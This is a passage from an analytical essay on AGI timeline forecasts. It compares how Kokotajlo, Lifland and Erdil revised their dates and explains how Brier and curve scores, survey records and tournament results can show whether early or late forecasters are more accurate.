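The milestone changes twice, so the dates do not form one continuous series. In April 2026, the AGI medians also moved about a year and a half earlier. The change in the last row is larger than it looks, because a Superhuman AI Researcher has to replace whole research teams, which is harder than replacing programmers. In August, Lifland had not expected even the Automated Coder before 2030. The forecasts are also harder to compare because the group decided in August to forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically possible. Before then, its members had not all made the same assumption.

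The two men revised their dates in response to evidence, moving them later through 2025, when progress fell short of their expectations, and earlier in 2026, when it exceeded them. In August 2025, the month when Kokotajlo moved to the end of 2029, Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 210 historically, but he had thought that much faster progress was plausible. In November 2026, progress was faster than expected. Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's findings implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Three months earlier, even the version of their model with Kokotajlo's inputs had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by then.

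The April revision shows how changing one judgement can move a forecast date. Kokotajlo had thought that an Automated Coder would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, at 80% reliability. After seeing the model Claude Opus 4.6, he reduced that to one year. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, as he estimated, cutting the requirement to a third brings the forecast forward by log₂(3) × 4, or about 6 months. Most of the rest of his 18-month change came from shortening his estimate of the doubling time, which had been 5.5 months.

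#### What stayed the same

Kokotajlo gave an earlier date than Lifland in every row of the table except the last, where both medians fall in the same year. The order was the same in 2021, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2029 and Lifland's was 2060. By April 2025, the gap had shrunk from 31 years to three, and the time remaining until Lifland's median had gone from five times as long as Kokotajlo's to about twice as long. A rank correlation would show perfect stability over this period because the order didn't change, even though the gap shrank by nine-tenths.

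Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts also weaken the case for a fixed personal tendency. His Metaculus forecasts imply a median AGI date of roughly 2070 as of 2018 and 2050 as of early 2020, though these are rough reconstructions from his probabilities for 2040. By November 2020 he gave a 50% chance that the "point of no return", which is not the same as AGI, would come by 2030. Even so, Kokotajlo, now known for some of the earliest dates in the field, once gave a later date than Lifland did in 2021.

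The two men also have a lasting disagreement that their medians don't show. In August 2026, their medians for the Automated Coder were about two years apart, but Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland's 90% point was October 2070. Both used the same model. Kokotajlo mostly accepted its output and became more confident because three calculation methods agreed. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown flaws in the model and for data shortages. He had made a similar allowance in 2025 and thought that events had proved him right. His published forecasts fit either explanation of this caution, that it is a trait or that it is a reasoned lesson from experience.

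There is also evidence of social influence on forecasts. Lifland writes that in 2021 he gave less weight to early dates because people in AI safety seemed to be selected for expecting them. In 2024 he moved his forecast from 2038 to 2035, partly, he says, because he had spent time with people who had shorter timelines. Kokotajlo's median fell from 2029 to 2027 in 2022, the year he joined OpenAI. He estimates that coding speed-up takes five months to double, which is longer than the survey data suggest, partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt. The inputs to a quantitative model can therefore reflect other people's opinions even when the calculation looks independent.

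### Erdil and the limits of shared evidence

Erdil's forecast started much further from Kokotajlo's than Lifland's did. Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then both researchers at Epoch AI, compared their expectations in a conversation that Epoch published as *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, a post by someone who had not heard the recording, puts Erdil's forecast for AI that transforms the economy at 30 to 35 years or more and Barnett's at 10 to 15. Patel titled the opening chapter of his 2025 interview with Erdil "AGI will take another 3 decades".

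By November 2026, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. If these forecasts describe similar events, his date moved at least 15 years earlier in less than two years. It was still much later than that of Kokotajlo, who expected superintelligence in 2027. Erdil had also become a researcher at Google DeepMind, so influence from colleagues or access to unreleased models, as well as other new evidence, could have shortened his timeline.

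Erdil and Kokotajlo's remaining disagreement about the next few years is almost entirely about whether a software-only singularity will happen. Patel reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and that Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. In the conversation itself, Erdil puts the chance of a software-only singularity at 10–20% over three years, and Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%. Since the two pairs of estimates are nearly the same, learning whether the feedback loop works would remove most of the gap for 2029. It would not settle what happens if the loop fails. If full automation would follow soon after an explosion, Erdil's 20% and his median of 2040 together imply about a 38% chance of full automation by 2040 without an early explosion, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5.

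Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed, so he is not pessimistic about AI in general. Like the respondents to the 2019 survey, he expects narrow milestones early and full automation late.

Other commentators revised their forecasts by very different amounts in response to METR's assessment. Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that earlier in the year he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. After three months of debates and watching AI progress, he expected it by 2030. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, and said people should have made many of these revisions months earlier. Tadepalli thought people were updating too quickly.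 Some commentators may have responded less because they already expected the result, and others because they doubted what it meant. A study that recorded only the size of each revision could not distinguish these reasons, so forecasters should state beforehand what they expect an evaluation to find and how they would respond.

### Why a few public forecasters are not enough

If most AI researchers moved their dates by years but stayed in the same order from earliest to latest, evidence would explain the changes over time, and something lasting would explain the differences between people. The lasting difference could be a habit of caution, but it could equally be a model of progress whose central assumption nobody has yet tested. Conditional forecasts, in which researchers give the date they would expect if that assumption proved false, could distinguish these explanations. Someone whose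 late date depends on the model should give an early date under that condition, whereas someone simply inclined towards late dates would accept that the assumption was false but find another reason for delay.

The record of Kokotajlo, Lifland and Erdil cannot show which pattern is typical. Two people can be ranked in only two orders, so Kokotajlo's lead over Lifland is very little evidence of rank-order stability, however often they repeat their forecasts. The two men also work together, use the same model and read each other's reasons, so their revisions are far from independent. They revise their dates every few months as part of their job, whereas many AI researchers have given the subject little thought.

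Collections of public statements also make researchers' timelines look less stable than they are, because a famous researcher who changes his mind is more likely to make news than one who repeats an old forecast. Hastings-Woodhouse mentions that after ChatGPT appeared, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, shortened their timelines from many decades to as little as five years, and notes that such examples are much easier to find than examples of people lengthening theirs.

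## Scoring whether the differences predict who is right

For five years, Kokotajlo gave earlier dates than Lifland, but this does not show which was the better forecaster. Finding out requires comparing their forecasts with events under a scoring rule chosen beforehand. Otherwise, a person who gave something a 60% chance can claim to have been right whether or not it happened.

### Scoring a single probability

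The usual rule is the Brier score. It treats the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

Each forecast's score is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If an event happens, someone who gave it 60% scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, and someone who gave it 15% scores 0.72. If it does not happen, the first scores 0.36 and the second 0.02. Answering 50% to everything always scores 0.25, so a person with a higher average would have done better by answering 50% every time.

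The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so exaggerating a forecast worsens its expected score. Someone who believes an event has a 60% chance and reports 60% can expect to score 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Reporting 100% would score 0 if the event happened and 1 if it did not, for a worse expected score of 0.40.

People can still disagree about whether a forecast came true. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who scored his own forecasts, had given 60% to a certain kind of progress on the video game StarCraft. He marked the forecast false, but noted that it was true on a somewhat plausible reading, which would have improved his score from 0.36 to 0.16. He also gave 90% to no human defeating the Go program AlphaGo, which earned him a score of 0.01 on a question he later called a "freebie". Easy questions like this one improve the score of everyone who answers them, so scores are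 comparable only between people who answered the same questions.

### Scoring a whole curve

A timeline forecast gives a probability for every year, and scoring only one of those years can be unfair. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an event that someone thought likely by 7 July and that happened on 14 July. On the single date the forecast fails, although it was nearly right. The remedy is to score every year and add up the results:

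curve score = sum over years of (*F*(*t*) − *O*(*t*))²

where *F*(*t*) is the forecast curve, read at the end of each year, and *O*(*t*) is 0 until the event happens and 1 from then on. Here are two invented forecasts for an event that happens in 2029.

| By the end of | Early forecaster | Late forecaster | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 30% | 5% | No |
| 2028 | 50% | 10% | No |
| 2029 | 65% | 20% | Yes |
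| 2030 | 75% | 30% | Yes |
| 2031 | 80% | 40% | Yes |
| Curve score | 0.57 | 1.50 | |

The early forecaster clearly wins, but at the end of 2028 the late forecaster would have been ahead, by 0.01 to 0.34. Each year that passes without the event worsens the early forecaster's score more than the late forecaster's, so a running score for AGI dates will favour late forecasters until the year AGI arrives.

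The first XPT question about AGI to resolve will not help much either. The question is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If Bostrom does not affirm it by then, both groups will score below 0.01.

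Forecasts of AGI dates therefore have to be judged through questions that resolve sooner, about benchmarks, revenue or particular tasks, and even these are scarce. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

### What AI researchers expected in 2016 and in 2024

The researchers who answered ESPAI in 2016 have the longest record. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) checked their median forecasts for 32 narrow milestones, such as writing a Top 40 song. The forecasts implied that about 9 would be feasible by early 2022. He judged that 10 were, with a range of 7 to 15 because some were hard to call. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the same milestones and found that the researchers got the overall pace "just right".

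The forecasts were much less accurate for individual milestones than in total. Levermore thought AI had generally moved more slowly than expected in games and robotics and faster in writing and coding, so the errors cancelled out.

Levermore gives the researchers' forecasts a Brier score of 0.19, and another version of his article gives 0.21. A forecaster who expected the right number of successes but didn't know which milestones would be met, and so gave each a 29% chance, would have scored 0.215. The researchers did only slightly better, although Levermore estimates that his shortcuts, such as rounding probabilities down, made their score 5–10% worse than it should be.

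He also tried multiplying or dividing every predicted wait by 1.5, and the score worsened to 0.26 or 0.27. Between 2016 and 2022, a researcher whose forecasts were consistently earlier or later than the median would therefore have scored worse than the median.

The later record is very different. In the 2024 ESPAI, the median researcher expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, around 2054. Todd recounts that OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow, in September 2026. A median of 2054 leaves a 50% chance of an earlier date, so the forecast was not necessarily wrong by 28 years. But if a researcher's probability had risen in a straight line from zero in December 2024 to 50% in 2054, it would have been about 3% when the solution came.

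In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts a similar question, whether AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one. The quarter of experts who gave at least 81% by 2040 score 0.04 or less, and the quarter who gave 30% or less score 0.49 or more. Todd, who is on the panel, had given a 7% chance by December 2027, which scores 0.86. He names Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics, but one correct prediction, picked out afterwards from everything that public figures have predicted, is weak evidence of skill.

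### Experts, superforecasters and company leaders

The groups in the XPT answered the same questions, so their forecasts can be compared directly. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute looked up the probability each group had given in 2022 to the AI results that occurred.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (contest problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
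| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and superforecasters were further off on every row. But the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

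Climate technology is one reason the totals were so close. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Experts in both fields were more hopeful about technology than superforecasters, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate.

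LEAP's forecasts are newer, but events have already overtaken several of them. Todd compares some of the forecasts with what happened, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports those for METR's benchmark of software tasks.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% from Todd, who was more bullish than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) at the end of 2026 | 23% from Todd, well above the group averages | 53% by the end of 2025 |
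| Longest task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion from superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The forecasts in every row err in the same direction, but the list exaggerates the pattern. Four of the five questions have a deadline at the end of 2026, and they can be judged early only because AI has already reached or approached the forecast. A question on which AI is falling short stays open until its deadline. For instance, Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading labs may prove too high. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment so far.

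Todd ranks the groups by how far they underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, experts less so, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Events that leaders predicted within six months typically took six to eighteen. Leaders rarely attach probabilities to such statements, so their scores depend heavily on the scoring rule. Suppose a leader who says an event will happen in six months is certain it will happen by then, and it takes eight. A Brier score on the single date is 1, the worst possible. On a curve score counted in months, the penalty is only 2, one for each month of delay. By that measure the leaders were off by up to a year, while someone who was certain that AI would first solve a famous mathematics problem in 2054 was off by 28 years. However, the leaders' statements are not a random sample of what they believe, and Todd chose which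 ones to compare.

The scenario *AI 2027* also did well. Events have moved 70–90% as fast as it described, though revenue has exceeded its forecast. Its forecast for the largest AI company's annualized revenue in September 2026 was $38 billion, while Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

### Early and late forecasters on the same questions

These comparisons are between communities. Epoch AI's analysis of a survey by the AI Digest is the most direct test of whether people who expect HLMI early make better forecasts than people who expect it late.

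The survey asked 421 people, around the end of 2024, what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Most came through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. They could forecast five benchmarks related to AI research, changes in OpenAI's own risk ratings, AI revenue and public concern, and could add a range meant to have an 80% chance of containing the answer.

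| Question for the end of 2025 | Value when the survey opened or soon after | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
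| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Epoch AI then split the forecasters into those who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later, and compared their scores on the five benchmarks. Scores ran from about −6 to 2, and higher is better. The later group scored slightly higher, averaging 0.059 against the early group's −0.014, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.39).

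This null result could mean that the groups are equally good or that the test was too weak to tell them apart. The *p*-value implies a standard error of about 0.085, so plausible differences range from a 0.09-point advantage for the early group to a 0.24-point advantage for the later one. If about 380 people received scores and the groups were similar in size, those advantages equal 0.11 and 0.29 standard deviations. Expecting HLMI by 2030 therefore gave people at most a slight advantage on these five questions.

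The result is much less informative about timelines in general. Most of these volunteers expected HLMI early, and even in the "later" group, about four-fifths expected it in the 2030s. The test therefore compares people with short timelines to people with slightly longer ones, and includes few forecasters like Erdil, who at the time expected to wait decades.

It also covers a single year, in which benchmark progress happened to land near the middle of the forecasts. People who expected HLMI early gave higher benchmark forecasts, and when the outcome falls between two groups' forecasts, neither group gains an advantage from forecasting higher or lower. The early group should have done better on Cybench and OSWorld, where scores rose faster than the median forecaster expected, and worse on SWE-bench Verified, where they rose more slowly. If FrontierMath had reached 75%, which one Epoch AI writer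 had thought reasonable, the early group might have scored better overall. The *p*-value accounts for chance in which people took part, but not in which year was tested.

When people answered the survey may have affected their accuracy more than their timelines did. OpenAI announced its model o3 while the survey was open, and the top score on the FrontierMath benchmark rose from 2% to 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that this result exceeded earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30 points too low before o3 and about 10 points too high afterwards. The typical forecast rose by roughly 40 points after a few weeks of news, so a fair comparison of the two groups should match people by the day they answered.

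Epoch AI also raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publication. If it calculated the group scores before that change, they slightly understate how well the early group did. The comparison leaves out revenue, where the median forecast was too low by nearly half, and public concern, where it was three times too high. Bullish forecasters may well have done better than others on revenue and worse on public concern.

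A much larger test is possible with existing data. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that the researchers in the 2023 ESPAI gave several milestones at least a 50% chance of being reached by 2028. Many of those researchers also gave a date for HLMI, and these dates range over many decades. Scoring each person's milestone forecasts as they resolve would show whether researchers who gave earlier HLMI dates were more accurate.

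### Whether accuracy lasts

Finding that one group did better in one year would be useful only if the advantage lasted, as it does in geopolitical forecasting. The Good Judgment Project, a series of forecasting tournaments funded by the US intelligence community from 2011, picked out its most accurate participants each year and put them in elite teams of "superforecasters". If they had merely been lucky, their scores should have fallen back towards the average the next year. Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who worked on the project, reported in 2015 that the superforecasters stayed highly accurate for two years in a row, over hundreds of questions. Some of this was due to the teams, which gave good forecasters motivated colleagues to argue with.

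*An IRT forecasting model* adds evidence from all four years of the project, using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a person's ability while allowing for the difficulty of the questions. Estimates of forecasters' expertise from the first three years predicted their Brier scores in the fourth better than their earlier Brier scores did.

The advantage has not carried over to AI very well, either in the XPT or in a comparison by the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who had commissioned forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he ranked Metaculus and himself first, then the XPT's AI experts, then its superforecasters, and last the forecasters on the platform Hypermind. The comparison covered only two benchmarks, and he had to judge the XPT forecasts against Metaculus's later expectations because the tournament's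 questions had not yet resolved.

One of the superforecasters' errors seems to have come more from missing news than from poor judgement. In the XPT's first stage, they put the top of their range for MATH in 2024 at 55%. Google's model Minerva raised the record from 7% to 50% in July 2022, around the time they were answering. Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have heard about it in time. Inside information can also make a forecaster look highly skilled. A commenter on his post who took part in both the XPT and Hypermind declined to forecast MMLU because they knew GPT-4's score months before the public did.

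Leaning towards the status quo works in geopolitics but may fail in AI. Most wars, coups and treaties that people ask about do not happen by the deadline, so forecasters who expect little change usually do well. In the XPT, the typical participant failed to beat a simple forecast of no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Expecting little change makes forecasts less accurate when benchmark scores double in a year.

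AI may be harder for everyone to forecast than other subjects. *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record* examined 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI and found that the site's forecasts clearly beat naive guesses. It disputes an earlier Brier score of 0.237, which is barely better than answering 50% every time, because that score came from a small subset of questions. Still, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, notes that Metaculus does worse on AI than on its questions as a whole.

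There is hardly any evidence that forecasting accuracy persists *within* AI. Ajeya Cotra came third of the 421 respondents in the AI Digest's survey and Peter Wildeford, a regular top forecaster, came fourteenth, which suggests that established forecasters do well. But these names were picked from the leaderboard after the results were in, and many forecasters who did worse may have had reputations too. In 2022, Steinhardt thought experts had underestimated progress even more than the forecasters he had hired, but a year later the experts did better. He thinks this is partly because the experts spoke casually the first time and made formal forecasts, with small rewards for accuracy, the second time. The AI Digest has since run a survey for 2026, and correlating the scores of people who took part in both would be the first proper measure of whether accuracy about AI persists.

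### When every question goes the same way

Even a long list of correct forecasts may contain little information, because AI results in different fields tend to improve together. A single new model can set records in mathematics, coding and cybersecurity in the same week. Someone who expected fast progress will be right about all three for the same reason.

The formula for the effective number of opinions in a community works for questions too. Suppose the results of ten questions have a correlation of 0.6 with each other. They then count as

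10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.6) ≈ 1.6

independent questions. A hundred such questions would count as less than 1.7, so adding more benchmarks from the same year is almost useless.

In the XPT, experts gave MATH's actual score 2.3 times the probability that superforecasters did, and the ratios for the other three AI results were 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. If the four results were independent, multiplying these ratios would give evidence of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. Nobody has measured the correlation between the results, but if it is about 0.6, they count as only 1.4 independent results and the evidence shrinks to roughly 4 to 1.

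An invented example shows how a general tendency to give high or low probabilities can look like skill. Each year, three people forecast ten AI milestones. The bull gives every milestone an 80% chance, and the bear gives every one a 30% chance. The third person, who knows something about the milestones, gives five of them an 80% chance and the other five a 30% chance. In a fast year, eight milestones happen, including all five that the third person put at 80%. In a slow year, only three happen, all of them among those five.

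| Average Brier score | Fast year | Slow year | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bull | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Bear | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Person who can tell the milestones apart | 0.185 | 0.185 | 0.185 |

After a year of fast progress, the forecaster who expected fast progress on everything has the best score, even with no idea which milestones would come first. Scores can distinguish skill from optimism only once they include a year of slow progress.

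#### Telling skill from a lucky lean

A natural first check is whether forecasters are calibrated, meaning that events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A bullish forecaster who is merely lucky may give 80% to events that nearly all happen in a fast year. That forecaster was too cautious, but no one is likely to criticize them for it. In the AI Digest's survey, 81% of the 80% ranges for the five benchmarks contained the outcome, which is almost perfect calibration. But those 684 ranges cover only five outcomes from one year. If Cybench and OSWorld had risen even faster, the same forecasters would have looked badly overconfident with the same ranges.

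Questions where change was slow are more revealing. Someone who expects rapid change in general will have overestimated these, while someone who understands AI should have seen that they would lag. Some respondents to the AI Digest's survey thought that more than 5% of Americans would call technology the country's main problem by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was about 0.6%. Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had underestimated progress on benchmarks but not on the tournament's other measures of AI, so a forecaster who raised every number would have done better on some questions and worse on others.

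In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario. Nardo (2026) finds in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that most of the scenario's technical forecasts held up and that most of its political and cultural ones did not. Kokotajlo expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological blocs, neither of which came about as he described. *AI 2027* similarly had China centralising its AI labs by mid-2026, but they still compete independently.

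These misses suggest that Kokotajlo tends to expect large changes of every kind. But that tendency alone doesn't easily explain his technical successes, because expecting everything to happen soon would have given him no basis for predicting the order of events. He correctly forecast that chatbots would come first, then models that write notes to themselves as they reason, then agents. He also forecast that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

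The best check is to score the same forecasters again in later periods, when outcomes have different causes. Forecasts that were always bullish would have scored worse than the median researcher's from 2016 to 2022. They would have done well on MATH and MMLU soon afterwards, gained little on the 2025 benchmarks and done very well in 2026. Someone who beat the median in all of these periods would have shown real skill, but no published record follows the same forecasters through all of them.

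### How much weight a good record deserves

One fast year should change the weights only a little. Suppose lasting skill accounts for 10% of the variance in people's scores on a single question. By the reliability formula for averages, ten independent questions would measure skill with a reliability of 0.53. If the ten questions carry only as much information as 1.6 independent ones, the reliability falls to about 0.15. Someone who scores one standard deviation above average on them will then score, on average, only 0.15 standard deviations above average the next time, rather than 0.53.

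Combining people's forecasts usually improves accuracy more than choosing between forecasters. In the XPT, the median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. For near-term questions about AI capabilities, a reasonable approach is to start from such a median and give somewhat more weight to people who have done well on earlier AI questions, especially ones that resolved in different years. Nardo's comparison is a reason not to give those people extra weight on questions about politics or culture.

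Weighting AGI dates by forecasters' track records requires even more caution. In the XPT, people's accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risks. The 2019 respondents' dates for HLMI were also nearly unrelated to their dates for narrower milestones, so accuracy on milestones may be a poor guide to whose HLMI date is right. If one forecaster says 2030 and another says 2050, and the first has the better record on benchmarks, raising the first one's weight from 50% to 60% moves the average from 2040 to 2038. The evidence so far does not justify moving it much further.
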